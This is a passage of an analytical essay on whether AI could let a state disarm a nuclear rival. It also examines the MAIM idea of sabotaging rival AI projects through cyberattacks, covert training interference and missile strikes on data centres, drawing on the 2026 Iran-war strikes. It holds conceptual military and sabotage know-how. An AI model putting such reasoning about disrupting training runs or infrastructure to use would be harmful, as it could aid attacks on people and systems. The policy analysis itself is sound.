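In a November 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable enough.

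Suppose the rival has 200 warheads, and an attack destroys each one independently with a probability of 0.99. On average two survive. The chance that none survives is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

An attacker with a 99 percent success rate per warhead would have an 87 percent chance of leaving the rival at least one. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.97 percent per warhead.

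Real failures would not be independent. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and a single decoy design might fool the software that analyses all of the attacker's sensor data. In the extreme case, the attack destroys all 200 warheads 99 percent of the time and none of them the other 1 percent. The average number of survivors is still two, but the chance of complete success rises from 13 to 99 percent. If the attack fails, however, the attacker faces 200 warheads instead of two or three.

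The attacker would also have to know that the chance of a shared failure was 1 percent rather than 20 percent, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Rodriguez interviewed Lalwani and published extracts, in which Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might reasonably doubt it, and would be risking American cities by acting on it.

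### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light within a short distance, so navies mainly search for submarines by sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searcher. Passive sonar listens without sending a pulse. Low-frequency sound can travel a long way through water, but layers of different temperature bend it, the seabed scatters it, and ships and waves add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

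AI could help detect submarines by picking out faint patterns in ocean noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection. He expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. However, his evidence comes from unclassified research, and navies keep their best sonar work secret.

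Most submarines also disturb the earth's magnetic field because they have steel hulls. The disturbance shrinks with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be a thousand times more sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that a conventional magnetometer can find a well-shielded submarine at a few hundred metres. A superconducting sensor a thousand times more sensitive might have a range of a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity might reach about ten. Even these ranges assume that engineers find a way to remove the noise from natural fluctuations in the earth's field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the signals such sensors could register.

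American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. An aerial drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour and detects submarines up to 5 kilometres away on either side sweeps

120 × 24 × 10 = 28,800 square kilometres a day

Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 such drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of the speed. Even daily scans would not track a submarine, since one moving quietly at 5 knots covers more than 200 kilometres between scans.

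*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that satellites could search for submarines. A moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites might see. Satellites could also fire laser pulses into the water, which the paper says could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

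Fetter and Sankaran doubt that satellites could find submarines by their wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, but a satellite could detect them only in its high-resolution mode, which requires knowing where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine makes no detectable waves. They also think that an underwater drone would need its own nuclear reactor to keep up with a missile submarine for long, and that the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Sanchez's abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, also concludes that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

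Some navies' submarines are easier to find than others'. American submarines can sail straight into the Atlantic or Pacific, while Soviet ones had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which partly explains the US Navy's success in tracking them during the Cold War. Magnetic sensors with a range of a few kilometres would be useless in the open Pacific but could detect submarines in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually keeps one on patrol, so an enemy would usually have to find only that one.

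China can partly make up for its geography by keeping its submarines in waters it controls. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, told a congressional commission in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* that one purpose of China's undersea forces is to protect its missile submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Mike Horowitz Testimony*, told the same commission that China could end up ahead in fielding new undersea technology, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. So the country with the best AI might not be the first to deploy large numbers of drones in a strait.

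### Missiles on trucks and in silos

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China displays its launchers in parades in Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training AI.

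Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and that each extra one would cost about $1 billion. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5–10 million, but by Fetter and Sankaran's figures each scans only about a hundredth of the area, so matching one large satellite would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The price of scanning a square kilometre has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite. Still, hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the ground almost continuously, which a few large ones could not.

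The software must then tell launchers from other vehicles. If it mistakes only 0.01 percent of ordinary vehicles for launchers, it will report 100 false targets in a region with a million vehicles. Defenders can make this harder by disguising launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on one that looked like an ordinary goods lorry. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well until testers changed the camera angle. It was then right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, but an attacker still wouldn't know which disguises the defender was saving for a war.

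Even a correct sighting of a mobile launcher goes out of date while the attacker's missile is in flight. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If it takes ten minutes, the circle is about 310 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the area grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover. In most published models, the attacker covers it by bombarding it with nuclear warheads, of which it has a limited number.

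Silos have known locations, but the missiles in them are hard to destroy. Doing so takes almost a direct hit, and the defender may fire the missiles while the attack is still on its way, which is called launch on warning. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, while missiles fired on low trajectories from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten. He thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are mostly in their garages. The attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea, and hit everything else before the defender could respond.

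Better missile guidance would reduce the deaths from an attack on silos. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if missiles became ten times more accurate, an attacker could destroy a silo just as reliably with warheads a thousand times less powerful. An attack on American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million. Pimpale argues that lower death tolls like these could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But an attacker would still need large warheads to destroy bomber bases and deep command posts, and Fetter and Sankaran expect an attack on the full range of targets to kill several million people.

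### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, as the American B-17s in the Philippines were. They survive by taking off on warning or scattering to other airfields in a crisis, and unlike missiles they can turn back. How many bombers survive therefore depends on how early the warning comes and how many crews are ready, and in peacetime usually few crews are.

AI surveillance could threaten bombers without following them in flight. An attacker that saw crews preparing to disperse might rush to strike, thinking this was its last chance. Cameras alone would rarely provide this view, though radar satellites would do better. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American bomber bases and two submarine bases and found that all four were visible at the same time less than 1 percent of the time.

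AI could improve the air defences that retaliating bombers have to get past, but it could also help the bombers. In 2007 Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences before bombing a reactor there, and lost no aircraft. A retaliating state could try the same thing if it still had a working cyber force after a nuclear attack.

### Missile defence

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, work out where perhaps hundreds of warheads are going, and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Attackers can add decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

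The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with roughly a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale. Like any modest defence, they would be most useful to a state that had struck first. If its strike left the enemy with only two warheads, that state could fire 22 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop both, assuming the interceptors failed independently. If the strike missed one submarine carrying 100 warheads, the same 44 interceptors would stop about 24.

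Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors much cheaper. The attacker has the advantage if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but the defender would gain it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States studied in the 1980s and dropped partly because of the cost.

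Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving than this. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the rockets 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research and administration free, total spending would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. He gives some reason to expect this, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But a hundredfold fall, from $10 million to $100,000, would need far more than automating office work.

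An orbiting defence would also take years to build, and the countries it was meant to disarm would be able to see it being built. They could respond by using more decoys, attacking the interceptors, or delivering weapons by routes that don't pass through space. For example, Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a harbour.

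### Command and control

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, command posts and communications that lets leaders detect an attack and order a response. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the United States' network. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI can't make a bomb penetrate deeper, so hacking is the more plausible danger to command and control.

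Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Isolation stops remote intruders, but spies can still tamper with equipment before delivery, and staff can carry in infected files. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. Isolation also can't protect the links that have to stay open. Submarines must be able to receive orders to fire, and leaders need warnings from radars and satellites. In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which an outsider might have sent launch orders to American missile submarines.

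Instead of attacking the weapons themselves, an attacker could try to jam launch orders or feed leaders false information. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used, but the Ukrainians kept fighting. More than 100 cyberattacks on satellite systems followed, all of them cruder. To Fetter and Sankaran, this suggests that the best attacks work once, against a victim who isn't expecting them. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to be able to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but says it might make operators distrust the system or delay it, and a delay could be enough to defeat the system in a ten-minute attack.

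Cutting communications might fail to stop retaliation, and might even set it off, because some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to enable retaliation if an attack wiped out the leadership. Russia reportedly still has it, according to the Modern War Institute.

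### What faster research could change

In *AI and International Security*, a paper on OpenAI's website, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the time that submarine retired. They offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates, but they note that AI shows promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea.

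*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a similar worry about how slowly navies build submarines. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If a rival's AI found a weakness in the design, a replacement might take another decade.

This scenario weakens some of the reassuring findings more than others. Fetter and Sankaran look 10 to 20 years ahead, and Sanchez speaks of the coming decades. If AI packs several decades of research into a few years, forecasts that depend on slow progress will become outdated sooner. But a magnetic signal will still fade with the cube of distance, and Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. Obstacles of cost and scale, such as building 100,000 underwater drones, fall between these two cases, and AI may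 well overcome some of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the case for a state AI project, expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib accept that this is possible but warn against assuming that AI can do anything. Pimpale's scenario assumes only AI that automates most office work and engineering design by the mid-2030s, not superintelligence. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead could go from there to a disarming strike in two to five years.

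Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states adapt. New submarines take a decade, but netting, decoys and faster trucks take much less time and don't require advanced AI. Defenders would see sensors spreading across the ocean or interceptors being deployed in large numbers, but they might not notice if the United States became much better at interpreting data it already collects. Better sonar processing would be an advance of this kind, and Sanchez thinks it is the one that would actually help. A sudden breakthrough there worries me less than a transparent ocean would, but for a time it could let an attacker know more than its target realised.

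Even then, the attacker would have to stake its survival on a new system. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and that its overwhelming technological advantage did not bring victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. These examples show that power can be hard to use, but they are weaker evidence about coercion, because a state that could credibly threaten to disarm its rival might get much of what it wanted without firing.

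On present evidence, the technologies that researchers can now describe seem unlikely to give any country a strategic monopoly over the United States or Russia. Such a monopoly is easier to imagine over a country that has few submarines at sea and keeps its mobile launchers in garages. A survey of existing sensors cannot rule out inventions that nobody can yet describe.

### Fear of losing the deterrent

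MAIM depends on what governments believe, so a government could act merely because it fears a rival will gain a strategic monopoly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the impression that a rival can find one's nuclear weapons might be enough to undermine MAD. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as causes of nuclear risk-taking. Pruet and colleagues add that a state is less likely to strike early if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's advance. A government might therefore be more likely to strike early if it believed Pimpale rather than Sanchez.

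AI can also strengthen a deterrent. Fetter and Sankaran describe how thousands of small satellites could replace the few large ones that now carry warnings and launch orders, so that destroying some would hardly matter. AI could generate fake radio traffic to hide a real command post, and the Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines. A country far behind in AI would get less from the advanced methods, but it could still buy simple equipment such as trucks and netting.

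Other ways of protecting a deterrent are more dangerous. A frightened state might prepare more missiles to launch on warning of an attack, let more officers order a launch, or build a semi-automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, although an AI system could miss something a person would grasp or be deceived by an enemy. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China have both committed to human control over nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means.

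Pimpale says a lagging state could also sabotage its rival's AI, as MAIM predicts, or negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors. He thinks sabotage would have to come early, before the rival had trained AI good enough to do the military research. A rival with cheaper factories might eventually outpace a state that relies on adding warheads and decoys. But adding them doesn't start a fight with a nuclear power, which is an advantage for a government unsure whether the danger is real.

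## Can an AI project be stopped, or built to survive attack?

A state that fears a rival's AI could undermine its nuclear deterrent can protect its weapons with more tunnels and decoys, or it can try to stop the AI project before it produces that capability. MAIM assumes that every major power can take the second option. If sabotage delays a project by only a few weeks, the threat of it won't deter much.

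Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The chips depend on a fragile supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research, and it would fall behind competitors that didn't.

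Blocking chip factories does less to stop a project that already has its chips. It would not interrupt a training run already under way, and it would hurt every country that buys from the factories, perhaps including the attacker. It would harm the project more if combined with an attack on its data centre, because the owner could not replace the chips it lost.

### Covert interference and cyberattack

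David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He agrees that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but argues that sabotage would only delay the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during the main phase of training, so they would probably notice interference long before the run ended. They could then resume training from a copy saved before the damage began.

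Interference sets a project back by roughly the time it goes undetected, plus the time engineers need to find the cause and fix it. If crude interference ruins a model within an hour, the project might lose a day. Subtle interference that goes unnoticed for two months delays the project by at least that long, but it has to be mild enough to look like bad luck, and mild damage may not help the attacker much.

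Hendrycks and colleagues expect covert sabotage to be hard to detect because training results are already unpredictable. They and Abecassis could both be right, since a developer may easily see that a run is going badly but struggle to tell whether an enemy is responsible. If the developer can't find the cause, it might restart from a good copy and hit the same problem again. The attacker would benefit most if the project kept failing for reasons nobody understood, but the attacker would then need access that survives repeated investigations.

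Other cyberattacks aim to destroy the hardware. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a project's chips and the rest carried on, the remaining work would take

1 / 0.89 ≈ 1.12 times as long

A run with six months to go would finish about three weeks late. Abecassis expects attacks on AI chips to have similarly limited reach, because the hardware varies, different organisations operate it, and they can switch off the power once they notice a problem. This argument is more convincing for a country's whole AI industry than for one project. A single large cluster usually contains thousands of identical chips running the same software, so one flaw might affect most of them.

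Past wars also suggest that cyberattacks have limited effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving countries with excellent hackers, and that precise, severe damage seems especially hard to achieve. But most of this evidence predates AI systems that can hack well.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities, which suggests that the record may be a poor guide to the future. A government with such a model could run many copies at once, each looking for a different way into a rival's network. A model that succeeds in tests may still fail in a real attack, because test networks often have nobody defending them. Breaking into a company's network is also only the first step in ruining its training run.

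Developers can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Under MAIM, the most likely target is the state with the best AI, and the attacker is a state that has fallen behind. The attacker may make up for its weaker model because it needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But if AI comes to favour the defender, the leading project could become hard to hack just when its rivals most want to stop it.

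### The data centres hit in the Iran war

Until 2026 there was little evidence about physical attacks on data centres. In February the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports that in early March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* says Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

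By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them in Iran, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). An insurance executive it quotes describes data centres as giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, which owners can do little to harden against bombs and drones.

In mid-September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was still repairing the sites and could not say when they would reopen. By then Iran had hit the Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles. In Delaney's estimate of the chance of MAIM, an attack counts only if it sets American AI back by at least six months, and these data centres were out of action for longer than that.

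But closing a data centre for six months need not delay its users' work by six months. Amazon told customers to move to other regions, and Chan described the disruption in March as local and limited. Amazon arranges its services so that losing one data centre has little effect, although an IT professor Chan quotes warned that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity for all the work.

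A frontier training run would be harder to move than a shopping website, because it may occupy a large share of its owner's best chips. The owner could still move it to chips that normally serve customers. Suppose a company trains its next model on 100,000 chips at one site and runs its chatbot on 200,000 similar chips elsewhere. If a missile destroys the training site, the company can move the run to half of the remaining chips, with less capacity for the chatbot. To stop the project, an attacker would have to hit the chatbot's data centres too.

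The Iranian strikes were also easier than an attack on a superpower would be. Iran hit commercial buildings just across the Gulf, whereas a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would have to reach the territory of a distant nuclear power. Iran also wanted to cause economic harm, not to stop an AI project, and said it had struck the Bahrain site again because Amazon served American military intelligence.

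### How much delay would be enough?

Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides. But he had not yet seen unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. The evidence is also weak because someone has to decide how much damage each imaginary attack does, so the result partly reflects what the organisers and players already believed.

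Delay might be enough for a state that only wants to avoid falling too far behind. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and sabotage cuts its speed to a fraction v of the follower's. The follower catches up after

L / (1 − v) months

A follower six months behind catches up in two years if its sabotage slows the leader by a quarter, and in one year if it slows the leader by half. If the leader responds with equally effective sabotage, both move at the same reduced speed and the follower doesn't catch up.

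In an intelligence recursion, the leader might be advancing ten times as fast as the follower. Halving its speed would still leave it five times as fast, and the gap would keep growing. To stop that, the attacker would have to cut the leader's speed by 90 percent. Sabotage that would be adequate in ordinary competition could therefore fail in the situation MAIM is meant to prevent, unless the attacker struck early or disabled nearly all of the project's computing power.

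Abecassis concludes that threatening only to delay a state's AI project would not deter a state that believed world dominance was at stake. MAIM would then have to threaten targets other than AI, which would make it deterrence by punishment and increase the danger of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to postpone superintelligence for some years, and a series of delays could achieve that. But each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair, so the attacker would have to keep finding new ones for years.

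### A triad for AI

An owner that wanted its project to survive could borrow the idea behind the nuclear triad, which makes an attacker solve several problems at once. The weights are the easiest part to protect, since one surviving copy is as good as the original, but the owner has to make copies and keep them far enough apart. Some Amazon customers permanently lost data after the Iranian strikes (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Amazon separates the groups of data centres within each region but keeps them all within 100 kilometres of one another, which gives less protection against a war than against a fire.

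More copies also give thieves more chances. If each copy has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, then ten copies carry a risk of

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

Two or three well-guarded copies in distant places are probably better. The owner can also encrypt them, but must then protect the key from both theft and missile strikes.

Computing power is much harder to protect, because nobody can copy a chip. The owner can spread its chips over many sites, as the UAE has begun planning to do. It had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection from aerial attack.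 These details come from anonymous sources, but G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

Dispersing an AI project can greatly increase the force an attacker needs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection to MAIM is weaker while a dangerous project occupies one or two enormous campuses, since an attacker could hit those and leave the rest of the industry alone. It becomes much stronger if the project's owner spreads the work across many sites to protect it.

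Even a dispersed AI project may not survive an attack in the sense that a nuclear force does. A tenth of the American missile force could still devastate the Soviet Union, whatever the Soviets had left, but an AI project in a race needs enough computing power to stay ahead of its rival. A project that loses nine-tenths of its computing power still has twice as much as its rival if it started with 20 times as much, but only a fifth as much if it started with twice as much.

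A hundred identical AI sites lack the diversity of a nuclear triad. If they all run the same software, a cyberattack that works on one may work on all of them, much as sinking a submarine takes all its warheads with it. Diversifying the sites would mean using different chips, software and perhaps operators. Companies avoid this because their engineers would have to make everything work several times over.

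Training one model across distant sites is difficult too, because the sites must keep combining their adjustments to the model. If each site has to send a full set of adjustments for a trillion-weight model, about two terabytes, over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips spend 94 percent of their time waiting. Exchanging adjustments only every 500 steps cuts the waiting to about 3 percent. But by then the copies of the model at each site have been trained on different text and have drifted apart, which can make the combined model worse.

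Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect progress in distributed training to help make big data centres unnecessary eventually, but they give no measurements. A project that uses AIs to develop better AIs might need less of this progress than they suppose. Thousands of AIs could do research from dozens of different buildings, since sharing code and reports, as human researchers do, takes little data. The project would need fast connections mainly for large training runs.

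Burying data centres is the most obvious protection against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say it would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, which makes it of little use to a government that expects superintelligence within three years.

Even a buried data centre needs power and cooling connections to the surface. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a one-gigawatt data centre has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. An attacker that couldn't reach the chips could still shut them down by damaging the connections. The owner would keep its chips, though, and could restart them after making repairs.

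McNamara compared missiles by the cost of what would survive an attack, and the same method works for data centres. The first gigawatt of the Emirati campus costs $30 billion. The survival rates in this example are invented. If a site like that had a 20 percent chance of surviving a war, each surviving gigawatt would cost $150 billion. If a buried site cost three times as much but had a 90 percent chance of surviving, each surviving gigawatt would cost $100 billion. A general might therefore prefer the buried site, but a chief executive might not. If no war comes, the company has paid three times as much for the same capacity, so it is unlikely to build one unless a government pays for it.

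### Why survivable projects undermine MAIM

Nuclear deterrence was more stable when each superpower's weapons could survive an attack, because neither side gained much by striking first or needed to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Under MAIM, survivability has the opposite effect. States are supposed to hold back because rivals can disable their AI projects, so a state whose project can survive an attack is free to race.

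Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues instead cite the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers left most of their cities exposed to missile attack. They would leave data centres similarly exposed, while Mazarr wants to protect them as the superpowers protected their missiles.

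A data centre running an intelligence recursion would resemble both a city and a weapon. Its owner would dread losing it, and its rivals would fear what it might produce. Moscow and Washington could leave their cities exposed fairly safely because destroying a city did not remove the threat from the other side's missiles. Destroying a data centre on the verge of superintelligence might remove the threat, so rivals would be tempted to attack an exposed one, much as Japan was tempted to attack the American bombers in the Philippines.

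This makes vulnerability less comfortable than it was under the ABM Treaty, but states shouldn't necessarily build bunkers for their data centres. A rival would probably see a bunker under construction and know that its chance to attack was running out. It might then strike the half-finished bunker, even if it had tolerated an exposed data centre for years. The slow construction that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would give the rival plenty of time to consider an attack.

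The first real attacks on data centres have pushed one government towards protecting them. The Straits Times' sources say that the UAE is considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. It has good reasons to do this that are unrelated to superintelligence. Any understanding against fortified data centres would have to let countries protect themselves from drones and terrorists without letting them build something a superpower couldn't disable. The ABM Treaty drew a similar line by limiting the number of sites and interceptors. A limit on fortification would be harder to agree on, particularly since protection against a neighbour's missiles also helps against a superpower's.

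### When only missiles are left

MAIM's escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage so that states can apply pressure without starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that these milder options will stop working. Frontier projects, perhaps with state support, will probably have much better security than today's laboratories, and could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix bugs. Better surveillance might also expose spies and saboteurs. If hacking and covert sabotage no longer worked, a state that wanted to stop a rival would have to threaten missile strikes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this would be dangerously unstable.

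A state might wrongly believe that a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threats believable, the state might fire missiles at the building and risk a nuclear war. With working cyber tools, it could act on the same mistaken belief and do much less harm.

Some countries could lose the ability to sabotage an AI project before others. China, for example, might still be able to hack an American laboratory when Russia no longer could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM becomes unstable even if only some adversaries lose this ability, because those states may see few other ways to survive. Good cyber defences could therefore reduce the number of attacks while making the remaining ones more violent.

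Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim this stage is certain to arrive, because nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cybersecurity. Defenders have one advantage, since a developer can use its newest model to secure its own systems before anyone outside has access to it.

If a project is dispersed over hundreds of sites, even missiles may not be enough to stop it. According to Mazarr, the attacker would then have to choose between using nuclear weapons and giving up. Most governments would presumably give up, which would end MAIM.

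Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM could last, because attacks on data centres do little to stop progress in algorithms and chip design. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in four years, even without faster chips. A state could hide 1,600 chips in an ordinary building. Nobody knows how much computing power a recursion needs, so it's unclear when MAIM would fail, but attackers would have to watch more and more places, and threatening to bomb data centres would become less useful as frontier AI stopped needing conspicuous ones.

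### Riding out the transition

If AI projects are going to become harder to attack anyway, a government could plan for that from the start. Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, which only a survivable force can do. They likewise want American AI to be resilient enough that an enemy would gain little by attacking it.

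AGI Rideout also proposes that the United States develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. This is the more ambitious half of the plan, because it tries to make coming second survivable. A government would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centres if it were confident that its own submarines and command system could withstand whatever the rival's AI invented. The plan aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow anyone down.

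Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but puts more weight on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to do much by themselves. Hardening would help because each side could keep working even if the other broke its promise.

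Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM also involved hardening American projects, but partly to keep an American victory possible. Chinese planners might struggle to tell from satellite pictures which policy a new bunker served. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique of AGI Rideout, warns that Beijing could take American hardening for preparation to break away and establish a monopoly. It also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, since protection would divert money and engineers from research.

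The critique's main objection is that riding out the transition might only delay defeat if a rival's AI began to improve itself quickly. Mazarr would reply that this is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. In that case, a state that fell behind would have time to respond, and attacking a rival would be a dangerous way to solve a manageable problem.

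If Mazarr is wrong, resilience could protect the project that other countries have most reason to fear. AI that compressed ten years of weapons research into one would leave them little time to develop countermeasures, especially any that required new submarines. A rival that lost control of its AI would also endanger other countries, however well they had protected their own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues would meet that danger by disabling the project first. Mazarr's resilience programme includes work on alignment and control, but a country that does this work thoroughly can still be endangered by a foreign laboratory that hasn't.

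## Red lines, detection and verification

Before a state can disable a dangerous AI project, it has to recognise the danger, and it can deter the project's owner only if the owner knows roughly which step, or red line, would bring an attack. Abecassis, in his critique of MAIM for MIRI, sets three conditions for a usable red line: nobody should be able to reach the feared outcome without crossing it, rivals must be able to see when it is crossed, and they must be able to explain it clearly in advance.

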